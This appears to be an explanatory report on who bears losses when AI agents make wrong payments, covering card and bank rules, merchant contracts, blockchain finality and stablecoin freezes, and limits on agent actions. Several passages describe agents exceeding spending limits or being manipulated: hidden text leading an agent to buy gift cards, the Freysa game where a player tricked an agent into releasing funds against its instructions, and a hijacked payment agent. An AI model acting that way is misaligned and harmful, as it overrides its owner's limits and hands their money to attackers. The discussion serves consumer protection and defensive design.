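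If the hidden text makes the agent buy $500 of gift cards itself, the scammer never obtains the owner's payment card. An owner who paid by credit card can still argue that the purchase was unauthorized, because the commentary on credit cards covers anyone who obtained the card "or otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery". The matching comment on debit cards mentions only a person who obtained the card or code through fraud or robbery. With either card, the bank could reply that the agent initiated the payment. If the scammer ran a fake shop and sent nothing, the owner can avoid this argument by disputing the charge for non-delivery.

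*An agent that exceeds its instructions* falls under the borrowed-card rule. Suppose the owner sets a limit of $800 and the agent pays $1,200 for a hotel room. The owner's best argument is that the bank or network knew of the limit, perhaps because it had agreed to enforce it, and approved the charge anyway. The claim would be that the bank or network broke its promise to block the payment. If the owner told only the agent about the limit, neither the bank nor the hotel had any reason to stop the payment.

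*When an agent follows vague instructions badly*, the owner has an even weaker claim. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines an agent asked to plan a family holiday for $5,000. It books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. Every merchant delivers what the agent ordered, so the owner has no grounds for a chargeback. A right to cancel with the merchant is more useful here. For example, airlines selling tickets in the United States must either let customers cancel within 24 hours or hold a fare for 24 hours without payment, if they book at least a week before departure.

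European law would not help the owner in the last two cases either. Under the EU's payment services directive, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, if the customer reports it promptly and within 13 months. The customer may have to bear the first €50, or £35 under the UK's version. Unlike in the United States, a grossly negligent customer can lose the whole sum. A bank might argue that giving an agent the card's security codes was grossly negligent.

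UK credit card users have a stronger right under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, which makes the card issuer liable alongside the merchant for breach of contract or misrepresentation when goods or services are priced above £100 and up to £30,000. But a hotel that provides the room its customer's AI agent booked has not breached the contract or misrepresented anything. The 14-day right to cancel online purchases does not help either, because it excludes hotel bookings for specific dates.

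### The contract with the merchant

The owner might instead try to escape the contract itself. Every US state except New York has adopted the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law that recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. According to the drafters' notes, such a program binds its user even if nobody reviewed the transaction, because it is the user's tool and people are generally responsible for what their tools do.

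The drafters assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions. They foresaw that AI might one day learn from experience and write new instructions for itself, and suggested that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. This leaves room to argue that an AI agent is more than a tool. But even if a court treated it like a human employee, the owner would still be bound by most purchases the agent appeared to have authority to make.

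Merchants are responsible for their programs too. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed them about a refund. A hotel may likewise find it hard to disown its AI booking agent's promise of free cancellation.

The model law lets people undo some mistaken transactions. West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. The individual can avoid the transaction if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must promptly report the error, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything they received, and not have benefited from what they received. A merchant cannot remove this right in its terms.

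Suppose a guest types "11 nights" instead of "1 night" into a hotel's chatbot, which immediately charges $2,200 instead of $200. Under this rule, the guest can avoid the booking by reporting the error at once. The rule would not apply if the chatbot had shown the total and asked for confirmation, because the guest would have had a chance to correct the error.

The rule fits a mistake by the owner's own agent poorly, because it covers an error "made by the individual" and the owner in item (d) never dealt with the hotel's system. The owner could reply that if the agent is merely their tool, its mistakes are theirs, just as its purchases are. That argument is consistent, but a hotel that displayed a confirmation page would still win. Where the rule does not apply, the ordinary law of mistake does, and the hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake.

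A consumer who has a defence against the merchant can often also use it against the credit card issuer. Regulation Z allows this if the merchant will not resolve the dispute, but only up to the amount still unpaid on the purchase. The purchase must generally also exceed $50 and have been made in the consumer's home state or within 100 miles of their address. State law determines where an online purchase takes place.

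### Recording what the owner authorised

A bank that receives a dispute can see what an agent spent, but it often can't see what the owner asked for. Card networks and technology companies have begun to record both the request and the purchase.

One method is the *agent token*, a substitute card number that works only for a particular agent. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes Visa's use of these tokens in its partnership with OpenAI, announced in June 2026. Visa says on its page about the partnership that it enforces the user's limits on spending, types of merchant and purchases that need approval. A token helps to show which agent paid, and the network can block a payment that breaks a limit. The network cannot detect that a purchase within those limits is wrong for the user, such as a hotel too far from the beach.

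A *signed mandate* records more of the instruction. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which it published in 2025, uses digital signatures for this. A digital signature is a code computed from a document and a secret key, and anyone can check it without knowing the key. If somebody changes the document, the check fails. A purchase made while the user is away works roughly like this:

1. The user tells the agent what to buy and signs a mandate with conditions, such as a hotel in Boston for two nights in June for at most $1,200.
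2. The agent finds an offer, and the merchant signs a description of the items and the price.
3. The agent accepts the offer if it meets the conditions.
4. The bank and network receive a separate record showing that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

If the user is present, they sign the final basket instead, which leaves less room for the agent to choose wrongly.

A mandate can help either side in a dispute. If the owner's mandate required a refundable room, it proves the agent broke the instruction. It may also weaken the hotel's claim that the agent seemed to have authority, if the hotel could read that condition. But if the mandate specified only the city, dates and price, it proves the owner authorised a room like the one they got. Wagman points out that a signature cannot prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or acted in the user's interest.

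OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, avoids the problem for now by asking the user to approve every purchase. Apetrei (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* that cardholders can check the final basket before the agent pays. This should catch most bookings of the wrong hotel. But if a user approves a purchase without reading the details, that approval is evidence that will defeat a later claim of unauthorised use.

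The networks have made much less progress on rules for deciding these disputes. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing card protections, but nobody has a rule for purchases that an agent was allowed to make but made badly. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express in November 2026 as the only card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI. Begeek's *Achats par IA* (2026) reports that the company has also announced a system that checks each purchase against the customer's preferences and limits before the agent pays. American Express runs its own network and issues many of the cards on it, so it can promise this protection without persuading thousands of other banks to share the cost.

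### The 2026 debate over who should pay

JPMorgan Chase began blocking AI agents from shopping with card details that customers had given them (PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money (PYMNTS, *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026).

Wells Fargo's statement is close to existing law when an agent exceeds or misreads its instructions, but it would be wrong when a thief uses a stolen credential. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guidance says that a contract cannot take away a consumer's rights under the statute behind Regulation E, so a bank's terms cannot treat a thief's transfer as the customer's own. In December 2026, California was examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who use agents,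 according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026).

FIS, which supplies payment technology to banks, told a House of Representatives hearing on 2 December that the rules of whichever payment system an agent uses should determine liability (PYMNTS's *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings* (2026)). The advantage is that these rules already exist. But the owner's rights would then depend on whether the agent paid by credit card, debit card or wire, which the owner may not have chosen.

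Merchants fear many disputes over orders they filled correctly. Quartz (2026) reported that both banks and merchants worried about agents overspending, buying the wrong items or making purchases that customers later dispute. Merchants have a strong objection to paying for such mistakes, because they usually cannot see the conversation in which the mistake began. The objection is weaker if the merchant's own sales agent took advantage of the buyer's agent, as in Wagman's example of an airline agent that quietly removes checked bags from a booking.

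Consumer representatives want the companies that build agents to pay. At a banking conference in November, an enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, has long campaigned for Regulation E to cover payments that consumers are tricked into making. That change could also help owners whose agents are tricked.

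Wagman suggests asking which party could prevent the harm most cheaply. When card networks introduced chips, they similarly made whichever side had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. If an agent breaks a clear limit, its provider can probably prevent the harm most cheaply, because it can test and correct the software for everyone. The provider can also spread the cost across all purchases. If one purchase in 200 goes wrong and the average loss is $80, covering every loss adds 40 cents to each purchase.

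A customer who regrets a purchase can blame the agent, and a provider that covered every disappointing hotel booking would in effect be offering free cancellation. A signed mandate records the customer's conditions, so the provider can cover purchases that break them without covering regret. It therefore seems reasonable for the provider to pay when the agent breaks a recorded condition and for the customer to pay when the instruction was vague. No US law divided losses this way in late 2026. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents' transactions to test existing consumer protection law in court.

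### Item (d)

The owner of the hypothetical agent should phone the card issuer at about 9:45, after the more urgent calls about items (a) and (c), and say the agent may no longer use the card. This protects the owner if another purchase is still on its way, but it doesn't undo the hotel booking.

The next call is to the hotel. It can cancel the charge without processing a refund until it sends the charge to its bank for settlement, often at the end of the day. A hotel is more likely to agree to cancel while it still has time to resell the room. If the hotel is in California, state law lets the owner cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking, as long as the stay begins at least 72 hours after the booking. Elsewhere, the owner may have to rely on goodwill, and could ask for different dates or a credit towards a later stay if the hotel won't give a refund.

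If the hotel refuses, the owner should check what its website showed the agent before payment. The card networks allow a dispute over a cancelled booking if the merchant did not properly disclose its cancellation terms. If "non-refundable" appeared beside the price, the owner cannot dispute the charge on that ground, even if the agent never mentioned the restriction. An American Express cardholder should also ask whether the company's protection for AI purchases covers this agent.

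The owner should not report the charge as fraud. The claim would be false, and the hotel could rebut it with the booking in the owner's name, made by an agent the owner had given the card to.

Without a cancellation right, a disclosure failure or special protection from the issuer, the owner loses the $1,200 unless they can use the room or transfer the booking. If a friend pays $700 for the booking, the loss falls to $500.

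## Undoing transfers on a blockchain

In item (e), the hypothetical agent sent 40,000 stablecoin units, worth $40,000, to a wrong address. A public blockchain has no bank or card network that can reverse the transfer. Thousands of computers keep copies of the ledger and accept a transfer only if it carries a digital signature made with the sending address's secret key. To return the tokens, someone normally has to sign a new transfer with the receiving address's key.

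Some people can change a balance without that key. A stablecoin's issuer can usually freeze its own tokens, a network's operators can refuse to process transfers from an address, and a community can agree to alter its ledger. Each of these has happened, mostly after thefts of tens of millions of dollars or more.

### Replacing a transfer that is still waiting

A new transfer waits in a pool until one of the network's computers adds it to a batch of transfers called a block. Ethereum produces a block about every 12 seconds and Bitcoin about every ten minutes. Until the transfer is in a block, the owner can try to replace it with one that pays a higher fee and sends the money to the owner's own address. The replacement must spend the same coins as the original or, on Ethereum, have the same sequence number, so that the network can include only one of the two.

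Replacing a waiting transfer to cancel it is most likely to work when the agent offered too low a fee, which can leave the transfer waiting for hours. Such a transfer can also go through long after the owner halts the agent. The owner needs the agent's secret key to replace it, so an owner who halts an agent by deleting its wallet loses the only way to cancel transfers that are still waiting.

### How a Bitcoin transfer becomes final

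Bitcoin's miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation. A transfer has one confirmation when a block includes it, and gains another with each block that follows. If two versions of the chain conflict, the network's computers follow the one that took more computation to build. A dishonest payer could therefore undo a payment by secretly building a longer version that leaves it out.

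In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 paper that proposed the currency, Nakamoto calculated how likely an attacker is to catch up with the honest miners' chain. Let *q* be the attacker's share of the computing power and *p* the honest miners' share. If *q* is less than *p*, the probability that an attacker who is *n* blocks behind ever catches up is (*q*/*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the attacker has 10% of the power, *q*/*p* is 1/9, so the probability of catching up from six blocks behind is 1 in 531,441.

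The true risk after six confirmations is higher, because the attacker has been mining in secret while the recipient waited. In the time honest miners take to find *z* blocks, the attacker finds λ = *zq*/*p* blocks on average, which is 0.67 in this example. The actual number varies around that average according to a Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counting rare random events. Adding up the attacker's chances for each possible number *k* gives

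P = 1 − Σ [λ^k e^(−λ) / k!] × [1 − (q/p)^(z−k)], with k running from 0 to z.

For a 10% attacker and six confirmations, P is 0.024%. More than 90% of that comes from the unusual cases where the attacker has already found three or more blocks.

| Attacker's share of computing power | Success after 1 confirmation | Success after 6 confirmations | Confirmations needed for a risk below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
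| 10% | 20.5% | 0.024% | 5 |
| 20% | 41.6% | 1.4% | 11 |
| 30% | 62.8% | 13.2% | 24 |

An attacker with more than half of the network's computing power will always succeed in reversing a transfer eventually. A Bitcoin transfer therefore never becomes final, and recipients decide for themselves how much risk to accept. Many wait for six confirmations, which takes about an hour.

### How Ethereum votes on finality

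Ethereum uses *validators* in place of miners. Each locks up at least 32 ether, the network's currency, as a deposit called a stake. Validators vote on a checkpoint every 6.4 minutes. A checkpoint becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the total stake have voted for it and then for the next one, so a transfer is normally final after about 13 minutes.

To finalise a conflicting version of the ledger, an attacker would again need votes from two-thirds of the stake. Any two groups that each hold two-thirds of the stake have at least a third in common, so validators with at least a third would have signed contradictory votes. The network would destroy their deposits, using their signatures as proof. Validators had staked roughly 36 million ether in early 2026, so the attack would cost at least 12 million ether, or $27 billion at the early November price of about $2,250.

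The owner of a halted agent has neither the computing power nor the stake to reverse a transfer. These figures mainly help the recipient judge when it is safe to spend the money.

### Asking the recipient

A willing recipient can return tokens within seconds. In October 2022 the exchange Crypto.com meant to move 320,000 ether, then worth about $400 million, into its own offline storage, but instead sent it to its account at another exchange, Gate.io. Gate.io returned most of it within about a week, and Crypto.com said it recovered the whole sum.

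Crypto.com knew whom to contact, but an ordinary address doesn't show who owns it. If it belongs to an exchange's customer, the exchange knows who that is and can pass on a message or restrict the account. The holder of a private wallet may be reachable only through a message attached to a tiny transfer. If the address belongs to a *smart contract*, a program that runs on the blockchain, the tokens can be moved out only if its programmers provided a way. Tokens at an address whose key nobody has cannot be recovered.

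There are few documented cases of an AI agent sending tokens by mistake. In the clearest, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given an agent called Lobstar Wilde a cryptocurrency wallet. In February 2026 a stranger on X asked the agent for a few hundred dollars to treat a sick uncle. It sent about 52 million of its own LOBSTAR tokens, around 5% of the total supply, with a quoted value of about $250,000. According to Pash, the agent had restarted after a crash and lost track of what its wallet held.

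The recipient soon sold the tokens for about $40,000, since few people wanted to buy so many at the quoted price. Even a successful restitution claim might have recovered only that amount, because restitution is usually based on what the recipient gained.

Someone can also trick an agent into sending money. In November 2024, a player in an online game got an agent called Freysa to pay out about $47,000 in ether, despite its instructions never to release its funds. The player told it that the function for sending money was the one for receiving it. The money was the game's prize, so nobody tried to reverse the payment, but the same trick could work on an agent that holds its owner's savings.

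### Freezing by a stablecoin issuer

A smart contract records a stablecoin's balances. The contracts for the two largest stablecoins, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, also contain a blacklist. When the issuer adds an address to the blacklist, the contract rejects any transfer of that token from the address.

Tether can destroy tokens it has frozen and issue the same number to someone else. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026) reports that Tether has returned about $1.2 billion after past incidents, and that Circle's contract has no automatic way to reissue frozen tokens.

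Tether often freezes USDT. It had frozen a total of $4.4 billion by April 2026, according to FXStreet's *Tether aids US law enforcement in freezing $344M in USDT* (2026). *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide by the law firm EMM Legal, reports that Tether blacklisted 4,858 addresses holding over $2.24 billion in twelve months. Tether has removed only 3.6% of the addresses it has ever blacklisted from the blacklist, and it permanently destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze in 2025.

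A 2025 US law requires stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when they receive a lawful order. Issuers disagree about whether to do so without one. In April 2026 hackers robbed Drift, a trading platform, and converted the proceeds into USDC, Circle's stablecoin, before moving them to another blockchain. Drift's customers complained that Circle had failed to freeze the tokens. Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, replied that freezing users' money at a company's own discretion would create a "moral quandary", and that Circle acts only when law enforcement or a court directs it to (Fortune (2026)).

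An issuer that waits for a court gives a thief time to move the tokens, but one that acts on its own judgement can cut innocent people off from theirs. Tether's 3.6% suggests that few of them regain access. Daodu (2026), in *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack*, noted that some of the wallets frozen after the theft from Binance in October 2026 did not belong to the hackers.

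An honest mistake is a weak reason for a freeze. *Whitepaper（Stablecoin Issuer Freeze Risk）* (2026) groups issuers' freezes under official requests, sanctions, money linked to crimes such as theft, and technical changes or major risk events. A payment to the wrong address fits none of these categories, and the recipient has done nothing wrong. A freeze would also lock the recipient's own tokens. If the stranger in item (e) already had 60,000 units, the issuer would freeze 100,000 to protect the 40,000 sent by mistake.

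Issuers sometimes help users recover tokens. In September 2020, Tether recovered about $1 million for traders who had sent USDT to a smart contract that could not return it. Issuing new tokens in that case took nothing from anyone.

### Blocking by validators

On 22 May 2025 thieves took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs as smart contracts on the Sui blockchain. They moved about $60 million to Ethereum. The same day, Sui's validators, a little over 100 organisations, began to ignore transactions from the thieves' addresses, which trapped about $162 million.

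Blocking an address does not return the stolen tokens to the victims. The validators therefore held a vote on a software change that would move the tokens without the thieves' signatures. By 29 May, voters with 90.9% of the stake had approved it. The tokens went to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security company. Cetus combined them with its reserves and a loan from the foundation to repay users.

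Critics objected that if about a hundred organisations can agree within hours to ignore one address, they can do the same to any other. Supporters pointed out that the vote was public and that validators on every network choose which transactions to process. The point about choosing transactions applies to the initial freeze, but it is a poor defence of the software change, because moving someone's tokens goes well beyond declining to process a transaction. A government could now ask Sui's validators to move a political opponent's tokens, and they could no longer say that this is impossible.

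Validators can also stop a whole network. In October 2022 a hacker extracted 2 million tokens, then worth roughly $572 million, from BNB Chain. Forkast reported that the operators suspended the network quickly enough that only about $100 million left it. The suspension stopped every other user's payments too.

### Changing the ledger after the DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million in ether. On 17 June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in its code to move about 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $50 million, into a copy of the fund. The fund's rules locked the ether there for about four weeks, which gave people time to debate how to respond.

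On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, most of the network switched to software that moved the fund's ether into a new contract, from which investors could withdraw their money. The change edited only those balances, so everyone else's transfers stood. In an earlier informal vote, weighted by ether held, about 87% supported the change, but the voters held only around one-twentieth of all ether. Miners, exchanges and users made the actual decision by choosing which software to run.

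Opponents argued that investors had agreed to be bound by the fund's code, and that a ledger is worth little if a majority can edit it. Some kept running the old software. Their version of the ledger still exists as Ethereum Classic, and the attacker kept the stolen ether there.

The DAO's investors were lucky that the stolen ether could not move for weeks. Nobody had accepted it in payment, so reversing the theft harmed no innocent recipient. After hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, some people called for Ethereum to reverse that theft too. Developers refused because the thieves were already exchanging the ether, and a reversal would have hurt people who had received it in ordinary trades. A sum like $40,000 is too small for any community to change its ledger to recover it.

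### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest crypto exchange. Malinga (2026) reports in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* that they emptied wallets on ten blockchains, so the theft tested most of these methods at once.

The issuers, Tether and Circle, acted first. Tether froze 971.1 million USDT 37 minutes after the main transfers, and Circle froze 823 million USDC three minutes later, according to *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (Novaknown, 2026), which draws on the analysis firm TRM Labs. *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the total frozen by Tether then rose above 1.5 billion.

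To avoid further freezes, the hackers accepted a loss of more than 12% in one conversion, exchanging $325 million in USDT for about $285 million in ether, which no issuer can freeze. *Binance's $6.4 billion hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026) describes this loss as the price of moving money beyond an issuer's reach.

Another $30 million was on Arbitrum, a network that processes transfers more cheaply and records the results on Ethereum. Nine of the 12 members of Arbitrum's Security Council can approve an emergency change. On 30 October the council temporarily replaced the software that passes transactions from Ethereum to Arbitrum. It then moved 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens from the hackers' address to a holding address without the hackers' key, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026).

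Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, saw the rescue as a test of how decentralised such a network is. Nine people could take any user's tokens in the same way. Arbitrum is not unusual in this, since by one tracking site's count, 79 of 83 similar networks give users no time to withdraw before a software change takes effect.

Nobody could freeze the rest. TRM Labs found that the hackers still had more than 420,000 ether and 18,270 bitcoin, worth about $2.4 billion. By 22 November the frozen total was $2.85 billion, and $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). The hackers had also put $149 million of bitcoin through coinjoins, which combine many people's payments in one transaction to hide who paid whom.

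Freezing stolen tokens does not return them to their owner. Unchained's *Abu Dhabi Ruling Gives Binance a Legal Path to Reclaim Billions* (2026) describes a court order that required 18 companies to keep the stolen tokens frozen until a hearing in December. The US government has asked a court for ownership of over $1.1 billion. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) presents this request as part of the effort to help Binance recover its assets. Officials also said $2.9 billion had been recovered, but Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that this figure combines frozen, seized and returned assets. Binance has not confirmed how much it has got back.

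Binance is also pursuing the bitcoin. It has sent notices of the Abu Dhabi orders through Bitcoin transactions, according to *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026). A notice can't stop anyone from moving the coins, but it may make it harder for an exchange that later receives the coins to deny knowing about the orders.

Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist* reports that Binance had replaced all the stolen assets by 12 November, so Binance will bear whatever it cannot recover. About 44% of the money was frozen, far more than the roughly 3% frozen after the Bybit theft. But freezing that much required the FBI and the direct attention of every major issuer in response to a record theft. The owner in item (e) cannot count on a similar response.

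### Errors inside one company's control

A company can undo a mistake far more easily if it still holds the money. On 15 October 2025 Paxos, which issues PayPal's stablecoin, accidentally created 300 trillion of the tokens, worth on paper more than twice the annual output of the world economy. Paxos destroyed them 22 minutes later and blamed an internal technical error. It needed nobody's permission, because the tokens were still at its own address. The objection in this case was that the contract had let Paxos create the tokens without checking whether it had the dollars to back them.

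Bithumb, a South Korean exchange, made a similar mistake on 6 February 2026. It meant to give customers prizes totalling 620,000 won, about $425. An employee entered the wrong unit, and Bithumb credited 620,000 bitcoin, worth more than $40 billion and over ten times what the exchange held.

The credits existed only in Bithumb's own database, not on the Bitcoin blockchain, so Bithumb could easily erase any that customers had not yet traded. It blocked the affected accounts within about 35 minutes and reversed 99.7% of the credits the same day. By then some customers had sold 1,788 of the bitcoin on the exchange, which briefly pushed bitcoin's price there down by about 17%. Bithumb had to ask those customers for the money, cover the shortfall itself and compensate others who had sold at the low price.

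An exchange that can edit its own ledger may lack the right to do so, as Quoine found in Singapore, or may choose not to, as Kraken did in November 2026.

### Payments between agents

AI agents increasingly pay each other, or pay for data and computing, in stablecoins. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey the systems they use. One is x402, which takes its name from the web's old status code for "payment required". A purchase works roughly like this:

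1. An agent asks a server for some data.
2. The server replies with a price, a token and an address.
3. The agent signs an authorisation for that payment and repeats its request.
4. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the server delivers the data.

The blockchain record can show that the agent paid, but not whether the data was any good. Zhang and colleagues call this payment-service decoupling. A buyer who receives an empty file through x402 has to ask the seller for a refund, whereas a card customer could dispute the charge.

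A single payment may be one cent, which nobody will try to recover. But an agent stuck in a loop can make 500,000 requests at that price and spend $5,000. If all the money went to one seller, the payer might get most of it back with a single email. If it was spread evenly over 2,000 sellers, each received $2.50, and recovering that would cost more than it is worth.

Stopping the agent also leaves other people holding authorisations it has signed. A facilitator can submit one until it expires. USDC's contract lets the signer cancel an unused authorisation, but the cancellation has to reach the blockchain before the authorisation does. The agent may also have given another program an *allowance*, a standing permission to withdraw up to a set number of tokens. The owner should set every allowance to zero.

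Some of the systems in the survey keep a running total outside the blockchain and settle it later in a single transfer. Before settlement, the two sides can correct an error by signing a new total. The seller has to agree, since it already has the agent's signature on the old total.

### Proposals for reversible tokens

In 2022 the Stanford researchers Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh proposed tokens whose transfers people could dispute for a limited time, such as three days. A victim would submit evidence and a deposit to a panel of judges. If the panel found the claim plausible, the contract would freeze the disputed tokens. After hearing both sides, the judges would either return the tokens to the victim or lift the freeze.

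Freezing is difficult if the recipient has already spent some of the tokens. Suppose the stranger in item (e) keeps 30,000 and pays 10,000 to a shop for a watch. The proposed contract would trace the tokens and freeze 30,000 at the stranger's address and 10,000 at the shop's. If the judges rule for the owner, the shop loses both the watch and the money.

A careful shop would therefore keep the watch until the three days had passed, which would make paying with the token slower than a bank wire, or it could charge for the risk. If one payment in 200 is reversed, a reversible dollar is worth at most 99.5 cents to the shop, so 40,000 of them would buy $39,800 worth of goods. Thieves would also try to exchange reversible tokens for ordinary ones immediately, leaving the dispute to whoever accepted the reversible ones. New York's banks had the same problem with recallable payments in 1974.

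In April 2025 researchers at Circle published a design in which a smart contract holds a payment for an agreed time. During that time an arbiter can return the money to the payer or release it to the seller, but cannot take it. In September 2025 Circle's president, Heath Tarbert, told the Financial Times that the company was considering whether payments could be reversible in cases such as fraud while still settling with finality.

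Holding back the payment seems the better approach. The seller can't spend the money during the wait, so no shop the seller would have paid with it can lose it. The seller bears the cost of the delay and can raise its price to cover it. Holding back payment suits purchases better than ordinary transfers, since someone paying a friend has no reason to appoint an arbiter.

### Item (e)

Suppose the agent sent the 40,000 units on Ethereum at 9:15. The transfer was final by the halt at 9:35. The owner first moves whatever is left in the wallet to a new address and cancels the agent's allowances. They then look up the wrong address on a public website that displays the ledger and see that the tokens are still there. If someone else can help, that person should do this while the owner phones the broker and the bank, because whoever controls the wrong address can move the tokens at any second.

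The table compares a token like USDT or USDC with one that has no freeze function, such as Dai, a stablecoin that smart contracts issue against collateral.

| Who controls the wrong address | Freezable token | Non-freezable token |
|---|---|---|
| An exchange's customer | The exchange may restrict the account and ask the customer to return the tokens | The same |
| A private holder who agrees to return them | The owner loses only small fees | The same |
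| A private holder who refuses or does not reply | A court can order a freeze, and the issuer may be able to reissue the tokens | The owner has to identify the holder and sue |
| Nobody, or a contract that cannot release them | The issuer may agree to replace the tokens | The owner loses $40,000 |

If an exchange controls the address, the owner should contact it at once with the transaction's reference number. Otherwise, the owner should message the holder and report the mistake to the issuer. Describing the transfer as a theft in the hope of a faster freeze would be wrong, since the recipient did nothing to cause it.

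Suppose a private holder does not reply. With a freezable token, the issuer will probably ask for a court order. If that costs $15,000 and succeeds, the owner recovers $40,000 and loses $15,000 overall. If the holder moves the tokens or exchanges them for ether first, the owner could lose $55,000. The attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 15/40, or 37.5%. That chance falls each day the holder is free to move the tokens, so the owner should check that they are still at the address before paying a lawyer.

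If the token cannot be frozen, no issuer could act on a court order. The owner loses the full $40,000 unless the holder replies or later sends the tokens to an exchange that has the holder's name.

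## Limiting an agent in advance so that its errors can be undone

When the owner in the invented case halted the agent at 9:35, the $250,000 wire and the transfer of 40,000 stablecoin units were already final, so the owner could only ask other people to send the money back. Before the agent ran, the owner could have capped its spending, held large payments for half an hour or restricted it to known payees, all without needing the recipients' consent.

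### Five classes of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, November 2026) proposes sorting an agent's actions into five classes, each with a default rule.

| Class | Meaning | Default rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The earlier state can come back exactly | Act, then notify the owner |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
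| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the result or make up for it | Never act alone |

Exact restoration (R1) has three conditions:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent or its owner already has the power to put that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

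Payments to other people fail this test. A bank statement records the old balance, but the payer cannot restore it alone because the payee has received the money. A wire to the wrong payee therefore belongs in R3 at best. A share purchase is harder to classify. The owner can always sell the shares, which suggests R2, but the cost of doing so is predictable only if the position is small compared with the market. Knight Capital could sell everything its router had bought, but it still lost more than $460 million. Limiting the size of an agent's position can therefore keep the cost of undoing a purchase tolerable.

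Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. They classed 333 tools as changing nothing (R0) and 115, or 21.5%, as irreversible (R4). The irreversible tools made up more than half of the 203 that change something. That share is high partly because Waghmare and Sufi count any message deliberately sent to an outsider as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. It also does not reflect how often agents use each tool.

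The labels are not very reliable. AI helped draft them, and Sufi, the only reviewer, mostly approved ratings that an AI had proposed in batches. Even so, his ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools. He put 67 of the others in a less reversible class and six in a more reversible one. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed a change. Since two passes over the same list can differ this much, an owner should check the class of every tool that can move money instead of relying on a published label.

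The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where different rules would have paused the run for approval. In 29 of these runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible.

| Rule | Harmful actions paused, out of 29 | Approvals requested in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
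| Ask before anything that changes data | 18 | 1,895 |
| Use the classes and track what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

The third rule looks much better than the second, with almost no drawbacks, only if a visit to a web page counts as a possible data leak. All 11 extra cases depended on that assumption, and without it the score falls back to 18. A replay also can't show whether a person would have refused the request.

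### Limits on spending and payees

The simplest safeguard is a budget. According to *APEX* (2026), if software checks every payment against the remaining budget before settlement, the total can't exceed the budget in that period, whatever the agent attempts. The budget resets each period, so an agent with a daily budget of $5,000 can still lose $35,000 in a week. A tight budget also blocks large payments that the owner wants.

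A list of approved payees would have stopped items (c) and (e), because the agent sent both to recipients the owner had no reason to pay. The list would not catch an overpayment to a genuine supplier, and someone has to update it whenever the business takes on a new supplier.

Approving alternatives in advance makes the list more flexible but leaves room for misuse. In *ActWithin*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider a business that has to make four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The owner approves a usual payee and a substitute for each payment, and lets the agent make one substitution. The correct plan is to send the 12 units to the substitute. But a hacker has taken over the agent, and the payment service can't yet check which plan is current.

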